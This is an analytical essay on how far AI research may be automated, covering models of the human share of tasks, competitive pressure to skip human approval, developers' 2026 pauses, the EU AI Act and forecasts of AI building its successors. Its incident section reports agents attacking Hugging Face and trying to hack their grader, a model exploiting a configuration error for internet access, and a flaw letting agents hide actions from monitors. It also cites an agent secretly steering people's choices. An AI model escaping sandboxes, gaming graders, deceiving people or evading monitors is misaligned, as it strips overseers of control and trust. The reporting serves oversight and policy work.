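People still work in Restrepo's model because computing power is scarce. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect this to a common comparison between people in a world of advanced AI and ants in ours. Under the economic principle of *comparative advantage*, an AI that is better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them, because computing power it uses for one job isn't available for another.

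Suppose that in an hour an agent can design 10 experiments or check 20 logs, while a person can design one experiment or check 10 logs. The agent is better at both. But if the person spends the hour checking logs, she saves the agent half an hour, which is enough to design five experiments, so the company gets more done than if she did nothing.

Agents cost about $22.50 an hour in Anthropic's supervision project, so the half-hour of agent time she saves is worth $11.25. The company should pay her no more than that for an hour's work. Comparative advantage means she has something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a wage she would accept. If a chip shortage raised the price of agent time tenfold, her hour would be worth $112.50. If a better model checked logs twice as fast at the original price, her hour would be worth about $5.60.

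### New tasks for people

The calculations so far have used a fixed list of tasks. In a 2016 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Aghion and colleagues summarise, research can automate existing tasks or discover new ones. If people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated share of tasks stays constant. This might explain why labour's share of income was fairly stable for most of the 20th century despite continual automation.

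AI development has already created new tasks for people, such as reading transcripts of agents' misconduct and fixing a reward formula that had led a coding assistant to avoid editing code. But AI can also do new tasks from the start, as Claude did when it made 800 software fixes.

A small model shows why this difference matters. It is an illustration made here, much simpler than Acemoglu and Restrepo's, and its numbers are not estimates. AI takes over people's tasks at a yearly rate *a*. New tasks arrive at a yearly rate *n*, as a proportion of all tasks, and a fraction *u* of them need people at first. If *h* is the human share of tasks:

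yearly change in *h* = *nu* − (*a* + *n*)*h*

New human tasks add to the share, while automation and the growing number of tasks reduce it. These effects balance when

*h* = *nu* / (*a* + *n*)

With *a* = 0.5, a human task lasts two years on average before AI takes it over. If *n* = 0.25 and *u* = 0.8, the human share settles at 27 per cent. This equilibrium is stable because a higher share falls and a lower one rises. If only a tenth of new tasks need people (*u* = 0.1), the share settles at 3 per cent.

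The amount of human work can grow even when the human share of tasks stays constant. In a laboratory with 1,000 tasks, people would do about 267. Over a year at these rates, they would gain 200 new tasks and lose 133 to AI, a net increase of 67, or 25 per cent. The laboratory might therefore have to keep hiring.

The fall towards the stable level could also be misleading. If people start with 90 per cent of the tasks, their share falls to 57 per cent after one year, 33 per cent after three and 28 per cent after five. Extending the first year's fall in a straight line would put their share at zero before the end of the third year.

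Faster progress doesn't necessarily lower the level. If *a* and *n* both double, the share still settles at 27 per cent but gets there in half the time. A fall in *u* matters much more. To bring the level down to 3 per cent through faster automation alone, AI would have to take over each human task after about nine weeks on average.

Jones and Tonetti are more sceptical about new tasks. If production needs every task on the list, a longer list can reduce output by adding another possible weak link. They prefer to treat innovation as finding new ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. On that view, reading agents' transcripts is a new way of supervising workers, and *n* may be much smaller than a list of new job titles suggests.

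### When skill depends on practice

The model assumes that people can always do the new tasks that need them. But if AI does nearly everything else, they may get too little practice. To allow for this, suppose the fraction of new tasks that people can take on depends on how much work they already do:

*u* = 0.8*h* / (*h* + 0.1)

When people do half of all tasks, they can take on 67 per cent of new ones. When they do a tenth, they can take on only 40 per cent. This formula is also an illustration made here, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. With the same *n* of 0.25, the human share settles at these levels:

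| Rate at which AI takes over tasks (*a*) | Average life of a human task | Human share if skill never fades | Human share if skill needs practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 27% | 17% |
| 1 | 12 months | 16% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 11% | 1% |
| 1.75 | 7 months | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 months | 9% | 0% |

If skill never fades, people's share of tasks stays above zero however fast AI takes them over. If skill needs practice, the share can settle above zero only if *a*, the rate at which AI takes over tasks, is below 1.75. Above that rate, people lose tasks faster than they can take on new ones, which leaves them less practised for the next new task, and the share falls to zero.

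Below the threshold, the human share can recover from a large cut in this version of the model. Even if a laboratory had cut it to 1 per cent, it would return to 17 per cent as long as *a* stayed at 0.5. Real skills might be harder to rebuild, since someone who practises very little may lose nearly everything. Replacing *h* with *h*² and 0.1 with 0.01 in the formula for *u* gives a sharper loss of skill at low levels of practice. With this change, the stable level is 22 per cent and there is a tipping point at about 4.5 per cent. Given the same models and supply of new tasks, the human share would recover from a cut to 10 per cent but continue to zero after a cut to 4 per cent. As *a* rises to 0.75, the stable level falls to 10 per cent, and any further increase in *a* sends it to zero.

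For comparison, the share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads grew from almost nothing to 26 per cent in six months, which is a yearly rate of about 0.6 if the list of tasks stayed the same. But this rate counts tasks as automated even though people still supervise them. The level where human involvement would settle also depends on *n* and *u*, which these figures don't measure.

### What would raise or lower the level

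How well AI can substitute for people probably matters most, since it determines whether a small amount of human work is worth a lot or almost nothing. Evidence from the wider economy suggests that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital as a whole and labour, which should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. They also note that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent even as computing power multiplied, as expected if the elasticity is below 1.

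That evidence supports a high human share of cost for as long as AI can't do some necessary tasks, but it can't show how long that will be. Within a single task, Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as perfect substitutes, so people lose their advantage once AI can do the last human tasks well enough. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones overrates the limits such tasks impose because he underrates how general AI's abilities will be. Coey (2025) adds that a scarce, slow sector gives everyone else a strong incentive to find substitutes for its output. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI research were inconclusive, and they measured how well computing power, rather than AI agents, substitutes for researchers.

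The human level also depends on the supply of new tasks that need people. Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so the companies were still finding plenty for people to do. But those totals include sales and office staff, and much of the growth came before agents could do long tasks alone. Later evidence, such as Claude's 800 fixes, suggests that AI now does some new kinds of work from the start. If that became normal, *u* would fall and so would the human level. The level would rise if more capable agents kept creating problems that only people could recognise or judge. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that some work is valuable because a person does it, as in sport. Saying what people want from an AI system might be work of that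 kind, though a model may learn to predict what they would say.

Whether an agent is cheaper than a researcher depends on what each costs to produce the same result. An agent's rate of $22.50 an hour is far lower than an engineer's, which seems to favour AI in research that consists mostly of writing and running code. But an agent that needed 100 one-hour attempts to do what a researcher does in a day would cost $2,250, which could well be more than the researcher's daily pay.

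In other kinds of work, people may remain cheaper for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do. It found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also warn that computing power may not keep getting cheaper so quickly. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013, though the specialised chips used for AI kept improving for longer. People would also become more competitive in research if chips or electricity ran short, and less competitive if models became more efficient.

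The resources needed to check work affect both how quickly AI takes over a task and how many people stay to review the results. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the work easily. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, with a fixed goal and automatic tests. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, but AI became much better at the same test within a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with designing new model architectures, where checking an idea takes a lot of resources.

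Where checking needs a person, the company has to decide whether the review is worth paying for, unless the law requires human oversight. Suppose a review costs $50 and finds 60 per cent of the faults that automated checks miss, and each such fault costs the company $10,000. Review then pays for itself if more than one change in 120 has a fault. If better models reduce the rate to one in 2,000, a review saves only $3 on average, so the company should stop. But if the company also gives those models bigger jobs, where a fault costs $200,000, a review saves $60 and is worth paying for again. More reliable AI therefore reduces the need for reviewers only if the fault rate falls faster than the cost of each fault rises. A program that could check open-ended work as reliably as a proof checker checks proofs would reduce the need much further.

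The evidence on skill is the weakest, because studies of programmers and radiologists give some reason to expect skills to fade but haven't measured how much people lose over years of working with AI. If skill does fade quickly, human involvement could fall to zero even while new tasks keep appearing that people could have done if they had stayed in practice.

Regular practice could prevent this. In the gentler version of the skill model, with *a* at 2, the human share would settle at 4 per cent instead of zero if staff did exercises that had the same effect on their skill as doing an extra 5 per cent of the laboratory's tasks. The exercises would not contribute directly to the next model, so a company comparing only this year's costs and output would have no reason to pay for them.

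## Allowing for decisions to keep people in or take them out

Whether a laboratory keeps people doesn't depend only on whether their work is worth what it costs. A contract or law may require the laboratory to pay for a $50 review that saves only $3. The laboratory may also dismiss a reviewer whose work is worth far more than her salary, if most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that each year she costs $200,000 and prevents $500,000 of damage, $400,000 of which would fall on other companies and the public. Dismissing her would leave her employer $100,000 a year better off, and other companies and the public $400,000 a year worse off.

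Human involvement can therefore settle above or below the level that the quality of people's work would justify. The outcome depends on developers' choices, which depend in turn on what their rivals do.

### Two developers and an approval step

A developer that waits for people to approve its models' work may fall behind one that doesn't. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This pressure can lead developers to take people out even if every developer would prefer to keep them in.

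Suppose developers A and B share a market worth 100 points. Each can wait for people to approve important changes to its models, or skip approval and move faster. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one skips, it takes 80 points and leaves 20 for the other. Skipping also makes a serious accident more likely. An accident would hurt the whole industry, so each decision to skip lowers each developer's score by 20 points on average. The table gives A's points first.

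| | B waits | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A skips** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B waits, A gets 50 points by waiting and 60 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by waiting and 10 by skipping. A does better by skipping either way, and so does B. So both skip and get 10 points each, although both would have preferred the 50 they would have got by waiting. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

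The numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on whether a developer gains more from skipping approval than it loses to its own accidents. Here it gains 30 points of market and loses 20. If approval were so quick that skipping it gained less than 20 points, both developers would wait for it. They would also wait if people improved the work enough that a laboratory without them fell behind. Competition mainly threatens approval that slows a laboratory down and protects people outside it.

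### What would make waiting pay

Liability can change the outcome. If a court orders a developer that skips to repay the 20 points its rival loses, skipping alone yields 40 points, less than the 50 from waiting. Waiting is also better when the rival skips, yielding 20 points instead of 10. But this works only if the developer can pay. If an accident would bankrupt it and it could cover only 5 of the 20 points, skipping alone would yield 55 and both developers would skip again. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient on its own.

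A shared rule with a fine works if the expected fine is more than the 10 points gained by breaking the rule. A fine of 50 points is enough if inspectors catch more than one violation in five. If they catch only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 100 points, the value of the whole market.

Verification can help even without a fine, provided the developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each agrees to wait for as long as the other does, and to skip for good once it discovers cheating. A cheater gains 10 points a round until the rival finds out, then loses 40 points in every later round. If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, cheating leaves a developer better off on average only if the rival takes at least eight rounds to notice.

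If the chance of another round is below 20 per cent, even immediate detection won't sustain the agreement. The chance could be that low if both developers expected the next model or two to decide the race for good. Self-sustaining acceleration would therefore make an agreement more valuable and harder to keep.

Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also warns that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse. A conditional promise is still the sensible one to make in the game, but its value depends on whether anybody builds a way to check that developers comply.

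Reputation could also give developers a reason to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which a careful company attracts recruits and customers, and rivals copy it. If a developer that waited won back 15 points of market share from a rival that skipped, skipping alone would yield 45 and both developers would wait. Amodei's evidence is that companies took more interest in a safety practice after candidates said it was their reason for choosing Anthropic over them. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to do the same.

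### Building AI to do research with people

Developers also choose what kind of AI to build. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) urge them to aim for *co-improvement*, meaning AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than AI that improves itself without people. AI got better at coding after developers worked on that skill, and Weston and Foerster want the same effort to go into collaboration. They propose benchmarks and training data for choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors with a researcher.

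They expect this to be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things and AI isn't yet ready to improve itself alone. They also expect it to be safer, because people could steer the research at every step, while an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal.

The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that people make the work better. Weston and Foerster point out that past breakthroughs, such as training transformers on text from the web, took human researchers great effort and many dead ends. That difficulty is a reason to want help, but there were no AI researchers at the time to compare the human ones with. They also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, so their argument from speed would weaken with time even if it is right today.

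Their argument from safety doesn't depend on people being better researchers than machines. People have to live with the results of AI development, which is a reason for them to make the main decisions even if a machine could make each one faster. But making those decisions is different from collaborating on research. A researcher can contribute ideas without having the power to stop a training run, which a board can have without doing any research.

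Co-improvement may not keep people in the loop for long. Weston and Foerster expect successful collaboration to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Records of researchers correcting an AI partner would also be good data for training an AI to replace them.

### The case for taking people out

Defenders of greater autonomy argue that human judgement limits what AI can discover. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton say that an AI agent trained on people's ratings can't find strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions, such as the outcome of an experiment. Weston and Foerster quote their admission that this approach leaves fewer chances to intervene and "requires a high bar of trust and responsibility".

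Silver and Sutton also see some safety benefits. An agent that learns from experience could notice that its behaviour upsets people and change that behaviour. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which could slow self-improvement.

AlphaGo Zero supports their main point, since it surpassed its predecessor without training on human games, but AI research lacks Go's fixed rules for judging success. The argument best supports letting agents test ideas that people would have rejected. A laboratory could allow such tests within a budget and still require a person's approval before anyone trains or releases a successor.

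Delay also harms patients if AI would speed up medical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it, but Amodei still favours slowing down. Weston and Foerster quote and reject the more radical view that AI will colonise the galaxy without much help from people and that we should be proud of our part in the process. That disagreement is about what matters, so measuring research productivity could not settle it.

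### How small delegations add up

A developer may also remove people without deciding to. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People's loss of influence in one area can spread to another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the state. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each step can look reasonable.

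Something similar could happen inside a laboratory. Suppose each new delegation removes 5 per cent of the staff's remaining ability to notice and reverse a mistake. That loss may be acceptable for one delegation, but after 20 the staff have only 36 per cent of their original ability left, assuming nothing restores it. In practice, some delegation helps people keep control. For example, an automated monitor can read transcripts that nobody would have had time for.

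Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied on the forum LessWrong that he doubted gradual disempowerment would be a threat if developers could, at little extra cost, make each AI system do what its owner intends. He worried more that a few people would use AI to seize power. Mowshowitz, however, argued in a 2025 post that gradual disempowerment is the baseline outcome even if AI obeys its users, because people would keep handing over power voluntarily.

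In the two-developer game, even a perfectly loyal AI adviser would have to advise developer A to skip human approval, though it could also tell A that both companies would be better off if both kept it. Better advice helps A only if it leads to an agreement that A and B can enforce. AI might help them enforce one by making inspection cheaper.

### What developers stopped in 2026

Developers halted parts of their own work several times in 2026, which is some evidence that people can still stop the loop. The first halts came after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. Amodei says the agents also tried to hack the program grading them.

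| Developer and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Training in its higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

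In each case the developer itself decided when to stop and when to resume. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its August suspension in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic's November delay, which didn't follow an incident, moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that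 staff used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

These halts show that executives could stop expensive work at short notice. They are weaker evidence that executives could sustain a long stop, because other work carried on. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued small-scale research during its delay, and Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, but an 11-day pause is little evidence of how much competitive harm a company will accept.

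OpenAI also needed AI to help it decide when to restart. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and staff closed the routes to the internet that the agents found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this. People can't stop work they don't know about, so their power to halt the loop depends on finding and fixing such flaws.

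### Calls for a slower pace

The July letter's signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask for a pause, and no work stopped as a result. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators but didn't halt any training either. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to acting on this agreement.

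In his November essay, Amodei announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The wait would give researchers time to study the new model. It wouldn't by itself put a person in the loop, because nobody would have to approve anything when it ends, and older models could work on the successor in the meantime.

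Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time such measures would buy, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. His median estimates for the delay are:

- about two weeks before AI fully automates AI research, if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress;
- about two months, if the wait were 60 to 90 days and applied to every improvement;
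- two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, from the six-week delay to pretraining.

The last figure is tiny because other research continues. All three are uncertain, but they suggest that stopping one large training run matters much less than limiting what AI contributes to research every day. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. At 14 days each, six generations of models would add only 12 weeks of waiting.

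Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to go further. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. In the game, a rival state corresponds to a third developer that a rule for A and B doesn't bind. A and B could delay briefly without losing their lead, but a long delay would need the third developer's agreement.

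On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. As of early December, there was still no law. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups can't. Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of that objection, but a company approaching the frontier would still have to pay those costs from a smaller revenue.

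### Laws that require a person

Some laws already require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

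Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, under a reform that The National Law Review describes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 barely applies to AI development inside a laboratory. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include AI research, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. A laboratory could let an agent write the training code for its own successor without a human overseer and still comply with Article 14, though it would need an overseer for a system that ranked its job applicants. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require developers to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't require a person to approve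 each step of development.

### A person who can refuse

A person who approves each step must also be able to refuse. To do that, she needs to understand the proposal and have time to examine it. Someone who must decide on 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The work must also wait until she answers, and her refusal must hold even when it costs her employer money. Her approval is only a formality if agents proceed when she doesn't answer, or if a manager can overrule her without giving a reason.

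Approval rates don't distinguish the two cases. A person who approves all of 1,000 proposals may have seen only good ones. Planting faulty proposals can test both her skill and her authority. If she rejects 15 of 20 faulty proposals and managers overrule 12 of those rejections, the approval step has stopped only three. Of the 17 that got through, five did so because she missed the fault and 12 because she lacked the authority to stop them. More training would help only with the five she missed.

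The outside evaluators that developers began to admit in late 2026 can examine and report, but they can't block developers' decisions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that access has to start early because testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

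OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe it was because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

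In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has close social ties to AI companies' staff, it has too few people, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

Evaluators without a veto could still affect the outcome if they report cheating quickly enough for rivals to respond, as in the repeated game. For this to work, each developer would have to trust the evaluators inside the other, and those evaluators would need access to information the company would rather hide. Amodei's legislative proposal would go further by giving a government agency the power to extend the waiting period and block a training run.

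## Writing a forecast that can be checked

People use "closed loop" for several different events, so an evaluator who watched every stage of a model's development might still be unable to say whether the loop had closed. To make a forecast checkable, the forecaster has to state in advance what must happen, how to measure it, who will judge it and by what date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends also stating how much people are involved and where.

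### Four events

The numbers and dates in this table are examples. A forecaster can choose others, provided she does so before the results come in.

| Event | Measure | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability**: AI can build a successor with no human step | Given computing power and an instruction to build a better model, a system produces one that scores at least 3 points more on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and no person acts in between | An outside evaluator who runs the test | End of 2028 |
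| **Use**: a developer does so | Every task behind the developer's best model is at AL5, including the decision to start training | Auditors who can read the developer's records | End of 2028 |
| **Low share**: people do very little | People do less than 5 per cent of the tasks, weighted by the hours each took before AI, for two successive flagship models | Auditors who rate a random sample of tasks | End of 2030 |
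| **Plateau**: the human share of tasks stops falling | Over two years the share falls by less than a tenth of its starting level, while the developer's best score rises by at least 15 points | The same auditors, with Epoch AI for the score | End of 2030 |

A test could show that AI can develop AI without people, even if the developer still employs all its staff. The instruction given to the AI must not say which abilities to improve or how, or the test would show only that AI can carry out a plan made by people. A low human share of the tasks doesn't show that development is running without people, since they might do only 2 per cent of the tasks and still be indispensable. The share could also be low and level off, for example at 3 per cent.

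A plateau is hard to confirm when the share is small. If all tasks count equally, auditors need to rate about 6,000 for each measurement to reliably detect a fall from 20 to 18 per cent, and about 28,000 to detect a fall from 5 to 4.5 per cent. Anthropic's index drew on about 15,000.

A plateau in the human share is weaker evidence of a stable level than a return to that level after a disturbance. If a developer adds reviewers after a security incident and the human share returns to its old level within a year, that level is probably stable. If the share keeps changing, the earlier plateau may have been a coincidence.

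### Approvals and missing evidence

Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* considers the handoff to AI complete only when agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. On that definition, a single human signature keeps the loop open, even though the signature may add nothing. In one trial the report cites, 86 per cent of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

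A forecaster should therefore say in advance whether an approval counts as a human step if the approver never refuses. She could count it only if the approver rejects, say, half of the faulty proposals that auditors plant. Apollo Research wants companies to publish that rejection rate, the decisions they reserve for people, and how much computing power agents may use on experiments without asking permission. Auditors would need all three to judge how companies use AI in practice.

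Auditors might not get the evidence they need to settle a forecast. METR's assessment of Anthropic was due to include a check on how much computing power went to safety, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that this check was dropped from the plan midway. If auditors can't see the evidence, the forecast should count as unsettled, because scoring it as "no" would reward forecasters who had bet on a company's secrecy.

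### What the published forecasts are about

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a probability of 60 per cent or more that an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" will exist by the end of 2028. He did not expect one in 2026, though he thought a proof of concept with a less advanced model might come within a year or two. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports his estimate of 30 per cent by 2027.

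Descriptions of the event changed as the forecast spread. Axios described it as a model "fully training its successor", but also quoted Clark on a system that makes a better version of itself when asked. These are different events, because a model could train a successor by following a recipe that people wrote, and the successor need not be better. The word "plausibly" also allows someone to judge that the event has happened even though nobody has tried it yet.

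Much of Clark's evidence concerns engineering. On a test of fine-tuning small models, for instance, the best AI systems scored 25 to 28 per cent by April 2026, while versions made by researchers at leading companies scored 51 per cent. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but his 60 per cent estimate depends heavily on his argument that the field advances mostly by scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

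OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target. A company can set a target it expects to miss, so the date implies no particular probability. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites Clark's essay and an OpenAI report for its claim that companies expect a complete handoff in 2027 or 2028. This claim goes further than Clark's forecast, which covers what a system could do but not whether anyone would let it.

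The AI Futures Project defines milestones by what a company would choose to give up. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

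Both definitions compare extreme cases that no company is likely to try, so whoever judges the forecast would have to rely on estimates. They also resemble Cotra's parity, the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. A company could reach that point and still keep its whole staff if people and AI together did better than either alone.

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, report that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long AI research projects in mid-2028. These extend METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, so AI would still fail half the tasks of the projected length. Clark puts that length at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. If it doubles every three months, as it has since 2024, it would reach nearly four working years by June 2028. Doubling every four months would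 give about nine working months, and the older rate of every seven months would give just over one.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about something much broader, the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert chose 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) chose 2047. Both dates are conditional on artificial general intelligence arriving before 2100.

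| Forecast | Date or probability | Closest of the four events |
|---|---|---|
| Clark: could build its successor | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Ability |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Ability, if it needs no direction |
| AI Futures Project: Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median in April 2026: mid-2028 | Ability, for coding only |
| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Ability |
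| Chan and colleagues: months-long projects | Mid-2028, tentatively | Part of ability |
| Forecasting Research Institute: artificial general intelligence | Median of 2050 for experts | None |

None of these forecasts gives a date for a low human share or a plateau. Most of them are about ability, so even if they all prove right, it would still be unclear where human involvement would settle.

### What 25 researchers expected

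*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies and nine in academia. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

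Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, but academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Both groups had heard the same definitions, so different definitions can't easily explain the split. Company researchers see unreleased models and have a commercial interest in optimism, while academics work in a culture that rewards scepticism. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying out experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

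The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before most of the 2026 evidence appeared. A single author developed the main themes, and a Claude model sorted participants into the categories used to compare the groups. The study is better evidence about why researchers disagree than about how many hold each view.

Its most useful material for a forecaster is what participants said would change their minds. One wanted to see AI train a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers almost unaided. Another wanted AI to propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a model with 30 billion. A-Evolve-Training's unattended work on a model of that size might satisfy a generous judge, but a strict one would object that people had set the range of changes it could search.

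One participant, a forecasting researcher, pointed out that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it. The 3-point gain in the test of ability has this weakness, because a system might achieve it through training on the kinds of question in the index. Unpublished tests would help, as would requiring the successor to be at least as good at AI research.

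### Separating words from the world

Forecasters who use the same term can mean different events. Chan and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" as years of progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues require capabilities to go to infinity in finite time, which nobody could observe. Field and colleagues read participants a definition that describes exponential growth that eventually needs no human intervention. People could still be involved in an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, but not in the later stages of one under the definition Field and colleagues used.

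Companies' recent statements are no clearer. In its piece *2027*, the newsletter therandomarchivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He described researchers and models working together on the next models, which could be true of almost any split of the work between them.

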